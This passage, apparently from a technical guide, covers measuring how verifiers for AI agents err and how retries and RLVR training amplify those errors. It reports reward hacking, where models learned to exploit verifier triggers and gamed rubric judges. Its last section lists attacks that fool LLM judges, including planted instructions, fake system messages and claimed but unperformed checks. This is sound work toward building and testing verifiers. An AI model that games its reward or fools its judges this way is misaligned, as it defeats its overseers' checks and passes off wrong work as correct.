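| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Main cause of failures |
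|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math line | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| String, numeric and symbolic checks in sequence | 87.3% | No verdict returned |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

Math-Verify is a library from Hugging Face. In its setting for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, 93% of the failures involved spaces and punctuation, although earlier work had blamed failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. For example, Math-Verify could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Faults like this are easy to fix once someone knows about them.

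The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs they both judged, so a published score can depend heavily on a setting the paper never mentions. The checker that runs three checks in sequence returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but was right on every one it judged, so it would benefit from a more robust parser but not from a better comparison rule. Builders should count missing verdicts separately, especially because a crash on a wrong answer can otherwise look like a correct rejection.

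The acceptance figures do not predict how often a checker will reject an agent's correct answers, because agents don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions. The figures also depend on the mix of reference answers, 2,000 of which Xin had invented to cover rare forms. Without those 2,000, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the string normaliser fell from first place to second. The method is best for finding specific faults with little effort, but estimating how much those faults matter still requires a sample of real outputs.

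### Models that judge answers

Cai and colleagues compared a rule checker and an LLM verifier on 500 answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, gave to MATH-500, a standard set of competition math problems. The rule checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while the LLM verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. In one answer that the LLM verifier wrongly accepted, the model had written an empty answer box over and over, when the correct answer was −50.

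The paper divides these counts by all 500 answers, which gives 16.2% and 33.6% for the LLM verifier. Gupta and Joshi repeat both figures alongside true error rates, although this verifier's true rates must be higher. It rejected 81 correct answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong, and the 168 wrong answers it accepted were at least 40% of the wrong ones. Since at least 168 answers were wrong, at most 332 were correct, and it rejected at least 24% of those. No possible split of the 500 answers into correct and wrong gives it a J above 0.04, so it was close to useless on these answers. If 52% of them were correct, which is this model's score elsewhere in the paper, the verifier accepted about 70% of the wrong ones and J was about zero.

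By the same reasoning, the rule checker rejected at least 16% of the correct answers. It was still far better than the LLM verifier, and its J could have been as high as 0.84.

Other learned verifiers do much better. Huang and colleagues tested ten models on answers that a rule checker had rejected, about 17% of which were correct. The best, a model trained for verification, had 90% precision and 86% recall. A general model, Qwen2.5-7B, had 84% precision and 51% recall. These figures imply that both accepted only about 2% of the wrong answers, but the general model rejected about half of the correct ones. These models may have done better largely because they could compare each answer with a reference, whereas Cai and colleagues say their verifier received only the problem and the solution.

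Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers, with exceptions such as the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. But the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may have been easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

### Test suites err both ways

Test suites can have large gaps in coverage. According to Gupta and Joshi, a version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests lowered models' scores by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, so many programs that passed the original tests failed the longer suite.

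But a longer test suite, though more reliable than the original, can also be wrong. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that extended tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so treating the extended tests as always correct would have given a false-acceptance rate roughly twice the true one.

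Adding tests to a weak test suite can make it reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model wrote extra tests to repair weak suites, and 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution. Running every new test on a known correct solution catches this fault with almost no extra work.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. That share of tasks isn't an error rate, because a suite with one excessively strict test may still judge most patches correctly. An auditor who examines only tasks that agents usually fail will also tend to find strict tests and miss lenient ones, and the share of broken tasks in that sample is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. To find lenient tests, an auditor needs a sample of patches that passed, like the one METR gave the maintainers in its study.

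### Differences that an average hides

A useless verifier can have high overall accuracy. If an agent is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate, though its J is zero. Reporting both error rates reveals the problem, but each rate is an average over easy and hard tasks and over different kinds of output.

*AutoVerifier* (2026) tested one LLM verifier on four collections of labelled answers and found it 91.2% accurate overall. Its accuracy was 96.2% on VerifyBench, 90.5% on a harder version of VerifyBench, and 86.8% on a collection of science answers, so the overall figure is too high for someone who needs a verifier for science.

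The difference can be much larger for a specific type of error. In Xin's audit, the checker that runs three checks in sequence accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. It accepted none of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative difference of 0.01% and so treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000. An agent that counts database records could be off by one on every table with 10,000 or more records and still pass.

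Small, deliberately constructed tests are good at finding such patterns. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a test of an LLM grader on 473 constructed cases, including correct answers in different notations, wrong answers and blanks. The grader made only three errors, each time accepting one of the 100 blank answers. A rule that rejects blank answers before they reach the grader would eliminate this error. According to the paper, the test does not replace independent labels on free-form answers.

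A problem's difficulty particularly affects how often verifiers reject correct answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that judge solutions without a reference answer. They measured difficulty by how often a varied group of models solved a problem, and found that verifiers recognised correct solutions more reliably on easier problems. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers in this study rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49% in the hardest.

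Each category in a breakdown needs enough outputs of its own. If a builder divides 300 wrong outputs equally among ten types of task, each type has only 30. Even if the verifier accepts none of the 30, its true false-acceptance rate for that type could still be 9.5%. It is usually better to choose a few categories in advance, where a mistake would be serious or the verifier seems likely to fail, and sample more outputs from each.

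### Why a measurement expires

The same verifier can have different error rates on answers from different models. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then used the same models as verifiers. They found that wrong answers from stronger models were harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. On the strong model's answers, the verifier's J could not exceed 0.17, even if it accepted every correct answer.

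Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers from both models. If the weak model is right 30% of the time, 55% of its accepted answers are correct. If the strong model is right 80% of the time, 81% of its accepted answers are correct. A builder who switches to the strong model and tracks only the quality of accepted answers will see it rise from 55% to 81%, and could easily miss that checking now adds almost nothing.

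A strong model's mistakes are probably harder for verifiers to catch because they are more plausible. Strong models may also fail mainly on hard problems, but this is a less convincing explanation because Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that verifiers caught.

Verifiers that compare answers with a reference may deteriorate differently. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker had lower recall for stronger models, averaging about 92% for two models that reason at length. Those models solved complicated problems that weaker ones could not, and the rules rejected some of their correct answers. The evidence that such checkers also accept more wrong answers is weaker, and Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis.

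A builder should therefore measure the verifier's errors again whenever the agent gets a new model or a new kind of task, or the verifier changes. Changes to the verifier include a new prompt for an LLM judge or a new version of a parsing library. If the agent is in training, the builder should repeat the measurement during training, not just take it at the start.

Keeping the old labelled outputs helps explain why a verifier's error rate has changed. Suppose the false-acceptance rate was 2% last year and is 8% on fresh outputs today. If today's verifier still accepts 2% of last year's wrong outputs, the increase probably comes from a change in the agent or its tasks. If it accepts 8% of them, the verifier has changed.

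## Predicting what selection and training do to those errors

A verifier's error rates describe how it judges a single output. An agent that retries until its work passes gets many verdicts and keeps only the favourable one. An agent in training gets many thousands and changes in response to them. In both cases, a builder who knows the error rates can predict part of the result.

### Retrying until something passes

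Suppose an agent's patch for the login bug is correct with probability p, and the agent keeps writing new patches until one passes. Let TPR be the verifier's recall, the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and let FPR be its false-acceptance rate. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability p·TPR, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)·FPR. A rejection only leads to another attempt with the same odds, so the chance that the accepted patch is correct is

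p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, this comes to 67% if the agent is right on one attempt in ten, but only 15% if it is right on one attempt in a hundred. More retries do not raise either figure. They only make it more likely that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact relationship: if an attempt passes with probability s, the chance of submitting a correct output within N attempts is the ratio above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. For the agent that is right once in a hundred attempts, this gives:

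| Attempts allowed | Correct submission | Wrong submission | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 7% | 38% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 84% | 0.2% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 8 percentage points of correct submissions and 46 of wrong ones.

The formula is easier to use as odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 18 here, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. For 90% of this agent's accepted patches to be correct, the ratio would have to be 891, which means an FPR of about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 3,000 wrong outputs. Verifiers A and B from the earlier example have ratios of 9.5 and 75. If the agent is right 1% of the time instead of 30%, the share of accepted outputs that are correct falls from 80% to 9% for A and from 97% to 43% for B.

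*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested this kind of prediction on 144 pairings of a solver model with a model that checks its solutions. It used a single round of checking to estimate each pair's expected gain, then let the solver retry up to ten times. The estimates tracked the measured gains more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because they describe the limit of many attempts.

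### Why later acceptances are worse

The formula assumes one value of p, but tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.01. On the first attempt, 86% of the accepted outputs are correct. After ten rejections, almost all the remaining tasks are hard, and only about 17% of the outputs accepted on the next attempt are correct. If the agent retries each task until an output is accepted, 55% of its accepted outputs are correct. With the average p of 0.255, the formula predicts 86%.

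Real tasks vary about this much. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Researchers noticed the effect on selection before they had a formula for it. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, keeps growing as a model makes more attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the usual ways of picking an answer, such as taking the most common one or the one a reward model scores highest, stopped improving before 100 attempts. In Iyengar's analysis of the released data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage on MATH, while taking the most common answer stayed near 43%. *The Limits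 of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied retries against imperfect verifiers, such as unit tests, that accept some wrong solutions. According to Iyengar, it showed that these false acceptances cap the accuracy of retrying, and that the best number of attempts is often small. The mix of easy and hard tasks helps explain why. If a wrong submission does any harm, more attempts eventually stop being worthwhile because the next accepted solution is too unlikely to be correct.

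Iyengar proves a bound that is useful when the number of attempts, N, is small. Compared with a verifier that has the same TPR but never accepts a wrong output, the loss in correct submissions is at most N times the average FPR. With an FPR of 1% and five attempts, false acceptances therefore reduce correct submissions by at most 5 percentage points. With a hundred attempts, the bound rises to 100 percentage points, which is uninformative because no loss could be larger.

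The formula overstates the benefit of switching to a stronger agent if the builder keeps the old FPR. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that the false-acceptance rate rises with the capability of the model writing the code, which agrees with the evidence that stronger models make more plausible mistakes. Attempts may also not be independent. An agent that reads the error message from a failed test writes its next patch with that test in mind, so the patch may fix the bug or only satisfy the test. The builder then has to measure p and FPR on later attempts too, because figures from first attempts don't apply to them.

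### Taking the highest score

Many learned verifiers return a score, so a system can generate N outputs and submit the one that scores highest. This method, called best-of-N, needs no threshold and always produces an answer. But it relies on the verifier's highest scores, which may be its least reliable.

Consider an agent that is right 10% of the time and a verifier that gives three scores.

| Score | Share of correct outputs | Share of wrong outputs | Correct among outputs with this score |
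|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 95% | 1% |
| High | 88% | 4% | 71% |
| Very high | 2% | 1% | 18% |

A system that retries until an output scores high or better has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, so 67% of what it submits is correct. Best-of-N instead submits the highest-scoring of N outputs. Let R be the share of outputs at or below a given score, R′ the share below it, and c the share of outputs with that score that are correct. The highest of N scores equals that score with probability Rᴺ − R′ᴺ, so, as Iyengar shows, the chance of a correct submission is the sum of (Rᴺ − R′ᴺ)·c over all scores. In this example, that chance rises from 10% with one output to 49% with ten and 57% with twenty. It then falls to 36% with a hundred and approaches 18% as N grows, because a large enough batch nearly always contains an output with a very high score, and only 18% of those outputs are correct.

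Whether real verifiers behave like this depends on their ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. A stricter threshold moves along the curve towards the origin, where the verifier accepts nothing. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of both methods on a given problem. The shape matters because TPR/FPR is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the chosen point. As computing power grows without limit, a system can retry with ever stricter thresholds, and best-of-N can pick answers with ever higher scores. Both methods therefore approach the same accuracy, which is determined by the slope of the curve near the origin.

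With the same amount of compute, retrying does better than best-of-N if the curve is concave, meaning that a stricter threshold always makes an acceptance more trustworthy. The curve in the example is not concave, since its slope is 22 for high scores and only 2 for very high ones. Dorner and colleagues confirmed their predictions with Qwen and Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems. They also show that results from a few attempts cannot, in general, predict results from many, because a small experiment mostly measures the middle of the curve. The outcome of a large one depends on the corner near the origin, where a labelled sample contains very few outputs. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that how far a method falls short of the best possible one depends on both the curve and the generator's coverage.

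Researchers have studied this fall after a peak for longer in reward models, where they call it overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained small "proxy" reward models and used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As selection or training optimized harder for the proxy's score, that score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then declined. The fitted curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so they could be used to predict the peak gold score for other sizes. Because the gold scores also came from a model, the paper measures how the proxy diverges from another model, not from human judgement.

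More training data for the proxy helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) raised the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the results fit well to a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of that number, which grows by only about 40% over that range.

### How verdicts become updates

In RLVR, the agent usually makes several attempts at the same task, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

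If two of eight patches pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted patch has an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected patch has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

Now suppose the verifier makes random errors that depend only on whether the output is correct. A correct output earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one an average reward of FPR. The difference between them is J, the Youden index, so a verifier with J = 0.5 gives half the signal of a perfect one. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ, which makes the average gap in advantage J/σ. From this, *Rate or Fate?* derives how the agent's chance of a wrong output, w, changes over time when the learning rate is η:

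dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

Apart from the minus sign and J, every factor on the right is positive, so the sign of J determines whether w rises or falls. If J is above zero, w falls towards zero and the agent learns to do the task. If J is zero, w doesn't change systematically. If J is below zero, w rises until nearly every output is wrong. Among verifiers with J above zero, a worse one only slows learning, which is what the paper's title refers to. The equation also implies that an agent that never produces a correct output (w = 1) cannot learn even from a perfect verifier.

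Selection depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR, while training depends on their difference, J. The verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 has a J of 0.85, which is very good for training. Yet when the agent is right on 1% of its attempts, 85% of the outputs that earn a reward are wrong. According to the theory, the agent still learns, because each kind of wrong output earns a reward only 5% of the time, while a correct one earns it 90% of the time. That argument depends on the errors being random. If the same wrong outputs pass every time, their average reward is 1, which is at least as high as that of correct outputs.

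False rejections have their largest effect late in training. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, so removing 99% of the remaining errors requires a tenfold increase in t. If it sometimes rejects correct outputs, w shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the same improvement requires a hundredfold increase.

### How well J predicts training

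*Rate or Fate?* tested the theory by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python with random errors added to the verdicts. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. Gupta and Joshi report that runs with J = 0.3 ended at 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with a clean verifier. Both noisy results were lower than the clean one, as would be expected if noise slowed learning over a fixed number of steps. They also differed slightly from each other, which J alone would not predict.

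Other experiments in their survey show how much error training can tolerate. When a study reversed the rewards for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed (J = 0.4), although the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. In another study, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing up to 15% of whole groups did.

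More training does not always make up for random errors. Many training runs include a penalty that keeps the agent close to its original behaviour. The theory predicts that, with this penalty, w settles at a value that depends on J instead of falling to zero. In one study that trained with such a penalty for a fixed number of passes through the data, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The claim that random errors only delay learning is therefore fair for long runs without the penalty but optimistic for many others.

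### Errors an agent can learn to cause

The clearest evidence on systematic errors comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which code can always solve correctly. They planted one kind of error at a time in the verifier and tracked both the model's reward and its true accuracy. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 problems per step.

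| Error planted in the verifier | Final accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Final accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
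| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Gupta and Joshi describe the "python" error as driving accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, but 85.6% is the result of a separate run with a perfect verifier. The model trained with the "python" error fell from 20.6% to 0.6%.

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false rejections did too, because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. J started near zero in these runs because the verifier rejected nearly all answers, right or wrong, but it rose as the models changed their outputs.

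Systematic false acceptances did more damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the advantages fell to zero and accuracy stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

"Certainly" and "python" are both single words, but "Certainly" led to a plateau and "python" to a collapse because of what the models wrote along with them. A model that opened with "Certainly!" still did the sum as before. A model that wrote "python" produced a short program and then made up its output, since it had no means of running it, so rewarding the word also rewarded made-up answers.

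Egashira and colleagues express this difference as a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculate the advantage that each output would have had under a perfect verifier, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of outputs containing trigger t, and A*(y) is the true advantage of output y. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. They trained OLMo separately with each of about 60 three-word triggers and compared the results with each trigger's conditional advantage and its frequency before training.

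| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to cause a collapse. For example, when the trigger was "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions and never gave an answer. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to do little harm, because the model finds correct answers first and the trigger becomes even rarer. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tend to cause a plateau whether they are common or rare, because the model learns them along with correct behaviour.

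These results explain why error rates measured before training can mislead. A verifier that accepted near misses only above the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate. When writing "python" earned a false acceptance only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. An instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" was unaffected by the error, so the same verifier can harm one model's training and not another's.

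The broad pattern held for three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the task was always the same kind of arithmetic and the errors were artificial, so the results don't show how often real verifiers contain triggers like these. Some do, since in several studies training against LLM judges collapsed after the model found an output that the judge would always accept.

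### Leaky tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied errors that nobody had planted. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short programming problems from MBPP, with rewards based on either the original tests, about three per problem, or roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. The training setup was otherwise the same, with five random seeds for each set of tests and 400 steps per run.

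The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the other version, but final scores on problems the models had not seen differed by only 0.20 points. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an upper limit of 0.75 points on that gap. The share of reward that went to false acceptances didn't grow during the 400 steps, nor did it grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, though for one of those two the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

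The original tests accept the same wrong program every time, so these errors are systematic. On problems with leaky tests, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on the other problems. In about one in eight of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so training reinforced only wrong programs.

So little followed probably because each error worked on only one problem, which left the models no general habit to learn. "Certainly" earns a reward on every sum, but a program that mishandles an empty list earns one only where the tests omit that case. Samples from the untrained models support this explanation. Training seems to have kept existing mistakes rather than taught new ones, since those samples already contained the same wrong outputs on 9 of the 11 problems that produced the most persistent errors.

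Still, a builder who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the model. A small audit before training would have shown where. The study sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and calculated the share of accepted programs that failed the larger test suite. This share correlated strongly (0.80) with where false acceptances later earned reward. The study found little harm, but it tested only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks. A more capable agent might find a shortcut that works on many test suites.

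### Rubric judges and growing errors

Results were less reassuring for rubrics, where an LLM judge decides which of a list of criteria an answer meets and the reward is a weighted total. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models not used in the training checked the judges' verdicts.

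Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise when trained on medical questions with the weak judge.

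The share of mistaken credits can rise even if the model isn't learning to fool the judge, because fewer new credits are genuine once the model has made the improvements it can. But the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, suggests that training with the weak judge did harm it. The score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's reward continued to rise. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end.

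The judges' starting error rates gave little indication of how much they would differ during training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria, about twice the strong judge's 4.8%. During training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong judge. Both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, treating something unstated as stated, or accepting a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. Judges can make these mistakes on nearly any question, so the mistakes reward a general way of writing, unlike a gap in one problem's tests.

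Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the turning point without a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the builder measures how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the measure closely tracked the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end. A builder could use the measure to decide when to stop training, though only this study supports it so far.

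Gupta and Joshi report that even after training with the strong judge, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who did not see it preferred the original, on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This is a fault in the specification, because the rubrics rewarded the presence of content and included too little about errors and padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and examines another possible cause, the step that adds the verdicts into a single reward. A weighted sum can give an answer credit for a later criterion even when the answer has failed a criterion that the later one depends on.

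### Which errors to fix first

For a system that retries or picks among attempts, false acceptances on hard tasks matter most. They lead the agent to submit a wrong solution when it would otherwise have reported the task as unsolved, and each extra attempt makes one more likely. After a false rejection, the system usually only needs to make another attempt.

In training, the most dangerous error is a false acceptance that the agent can get on many tasks by doing something it already does fairly often, especially if outputs that do this are wrong more often than others. Before training, a builder can look for such errors by sampling the agent's outputs, collecting the wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and checking whether they share a feature. If the 7 wrong runs that verifier B passed all include a long summary of completed work, the builder should find out how common such summaries are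 and whether runs with them tend to be worse. Seven runs are too few to settle the question, but they can suggest what to sample next.

False acceptances specific to single tasks are less urgent, but they inflate the training reward, so the builder needs a better verifier to measure real progress. Random errors and most false rejections are the least urgent. False rejections matter more when the verifier rejects everything from one type of task, because the agent then gets no signal on those tasks and cannot improve at them.

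This ranking is based on a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, most used mathematical tasks, and few used models above 32 billion parameters. Qwen is a risky choice for testing what verifiers do. In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, for which J is zero, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One possible cause is that the Qwen model had already seen the test, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their first 60%. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

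## Attacking a learned verifier to find its weaknesses

Sampling an agent's outputs before training reveals only the exploits the agent already produces. To find others, a builder has to attack the verifier. This matters especially for LLM judges and reward models, because nobody can inspect one and list the features of an output that affect its judgments.

### Setting up the test

The builder first decides what the attacker may see. The weakest attacker knows only that a model will read the output. Stronger attackers can also see the verdicts and keep the attempts that succeed, or read the judge's prompt, numerical scores or weights.

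What the attacker may change matters just as much. Suppose a judge reads a patch for the login bug together with the agent's summary. The attacker might control only the summary or the whole submission. Tests on mathematics usually either replace an entire solution or add text to a wrong one, and the results can differ greatly. In either case, the judge should have the same prompt and settings as in the real system.

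Every output in the test has to be wrong. The test's builder can submit text that contains no answer, or start from solutions that an oracle has rejected. But an attack can accidentally turn a wrong output into a correct one. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched for text that would fool Omni-Judge, a verifier for mathematics, and found 526 apparent successes. Accepting 491 of them was correct, because they contained the reference answer.

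The judge's ordinary errors can also look like successful attacks. In the same study, a 70-billion-parameter reward model under attack gave 80.9% of a set of poor answers a score of at least 4 out of 5. It gave 37.7% of them scores that high without any attack, so the attack accounted for about 43 percentage points. A simple fix is to test attacks only on wrong outputs that the judge rejects without an attack.

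The builder should measure false rejections in the same test, since a judge that rejects everything will withstand every attack.

### Counting attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability q and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
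| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A success rate of 1% therefore means little without the attacker's budget, which should state how many attempts the attacker gets at each task and how many times the attacker may query the judge while preparing them.

Even if every test attack fails, an agent that can try repeatedly may still fool the verifier often. After 300 failed independent attacks, the 3/n limit is still 1% per attempt, and at that rate an agent with 100 attempts would fool the verifier on 63% of tasks. To show that 100 attempts would succeed on fewer than 1% of tasks, the builder needs about 30,000 failed attacks, which lowers the limit to 0.01% per attempt.

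Real attempts are rarely independent, so the builder should report success per attempt and per task. Suppose an attacker makes 50 attempts on each of 200 wrong patches, and the judge accepts the patch in 150 of the 10,000 attempts, a rate of 1.5% per attempt. If the successes were independent, the judge would accept about 106 of the patches at least once. If it accepts only 12, the weakness is concentrated, and the builder should find out what those patches have in common. If it accepts 150 patches once each, the rate per task is 75%.

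### Classes of attack

**Empty or superficial content.** Without any access to the judge, an attacker can submit a blank, a punctuation mark or a phrase that announces a solution without giving one. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspect that large judges accept such answers because they sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's false-acceptance rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

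**Optimised text.** A program searches for text that moves the judge towards acceptance. With access to the weights, it can calculate which changes would raise the score fastest. With access only to the model's probabilities, it can try many likely phrases and keep the best. The search works because a yes-or-no verdict comes down to one number:

F = z(No) − z(Yes)

Here z(No) and z(Yes) are the judge's scores for the two possible verdicts, and the judge accepts the output when F is below zero. The judge computes F from everything in its input, so any text the attacker adds can shift F, even if it has nothing to do with correctness. A program that can read F can also use failed attempts to improve later ones, because F shows which came closest to being accepted.

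Keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence. Li and colleagues found the text that fooled the 70-billion-parameter reward model by attacking a model with 3 billion parameters.

**Instructions aimed at the judge.** The output contains a command telling the judge what to decide, a fake message from the system that runs the judge, or a ready-made verdict. The attacker needs to know that a language model will read the output, and knowing the format of the judge's prompt helps. These attacks work because the judge receives its own instructions and the agent's output as one stream of text. Someone other than the agent could also attack the judge by putting such instructions on a web page that the agent quotes. Huang and colleagues found that commands to accept the answer succeeded 35.5% of the time against Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 10.6% of the time against the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

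**Persuasive but invalid reasoning** looks like careful work but contains a false step or claims checks that nobody carried out. The attacker needs only to write fluently. The attack works when the judge relies on features that usually accompany correct answers. In Huang and colleagues' tests, outputs that only claimed to have verified or proved an answer, without giving one, fooled Qwen2.5-Math-7B 61.6% of the time.

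Invalid reasoning can also fool process reward models. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) inserted unfounded assumptions into solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B lowered its scores by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B lowered its scores by only 0.15. Invalid reasoning is the hardest class to test thoroughly, because someone has to confirm that each convincing argument is wrong.

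### Responses with no answer

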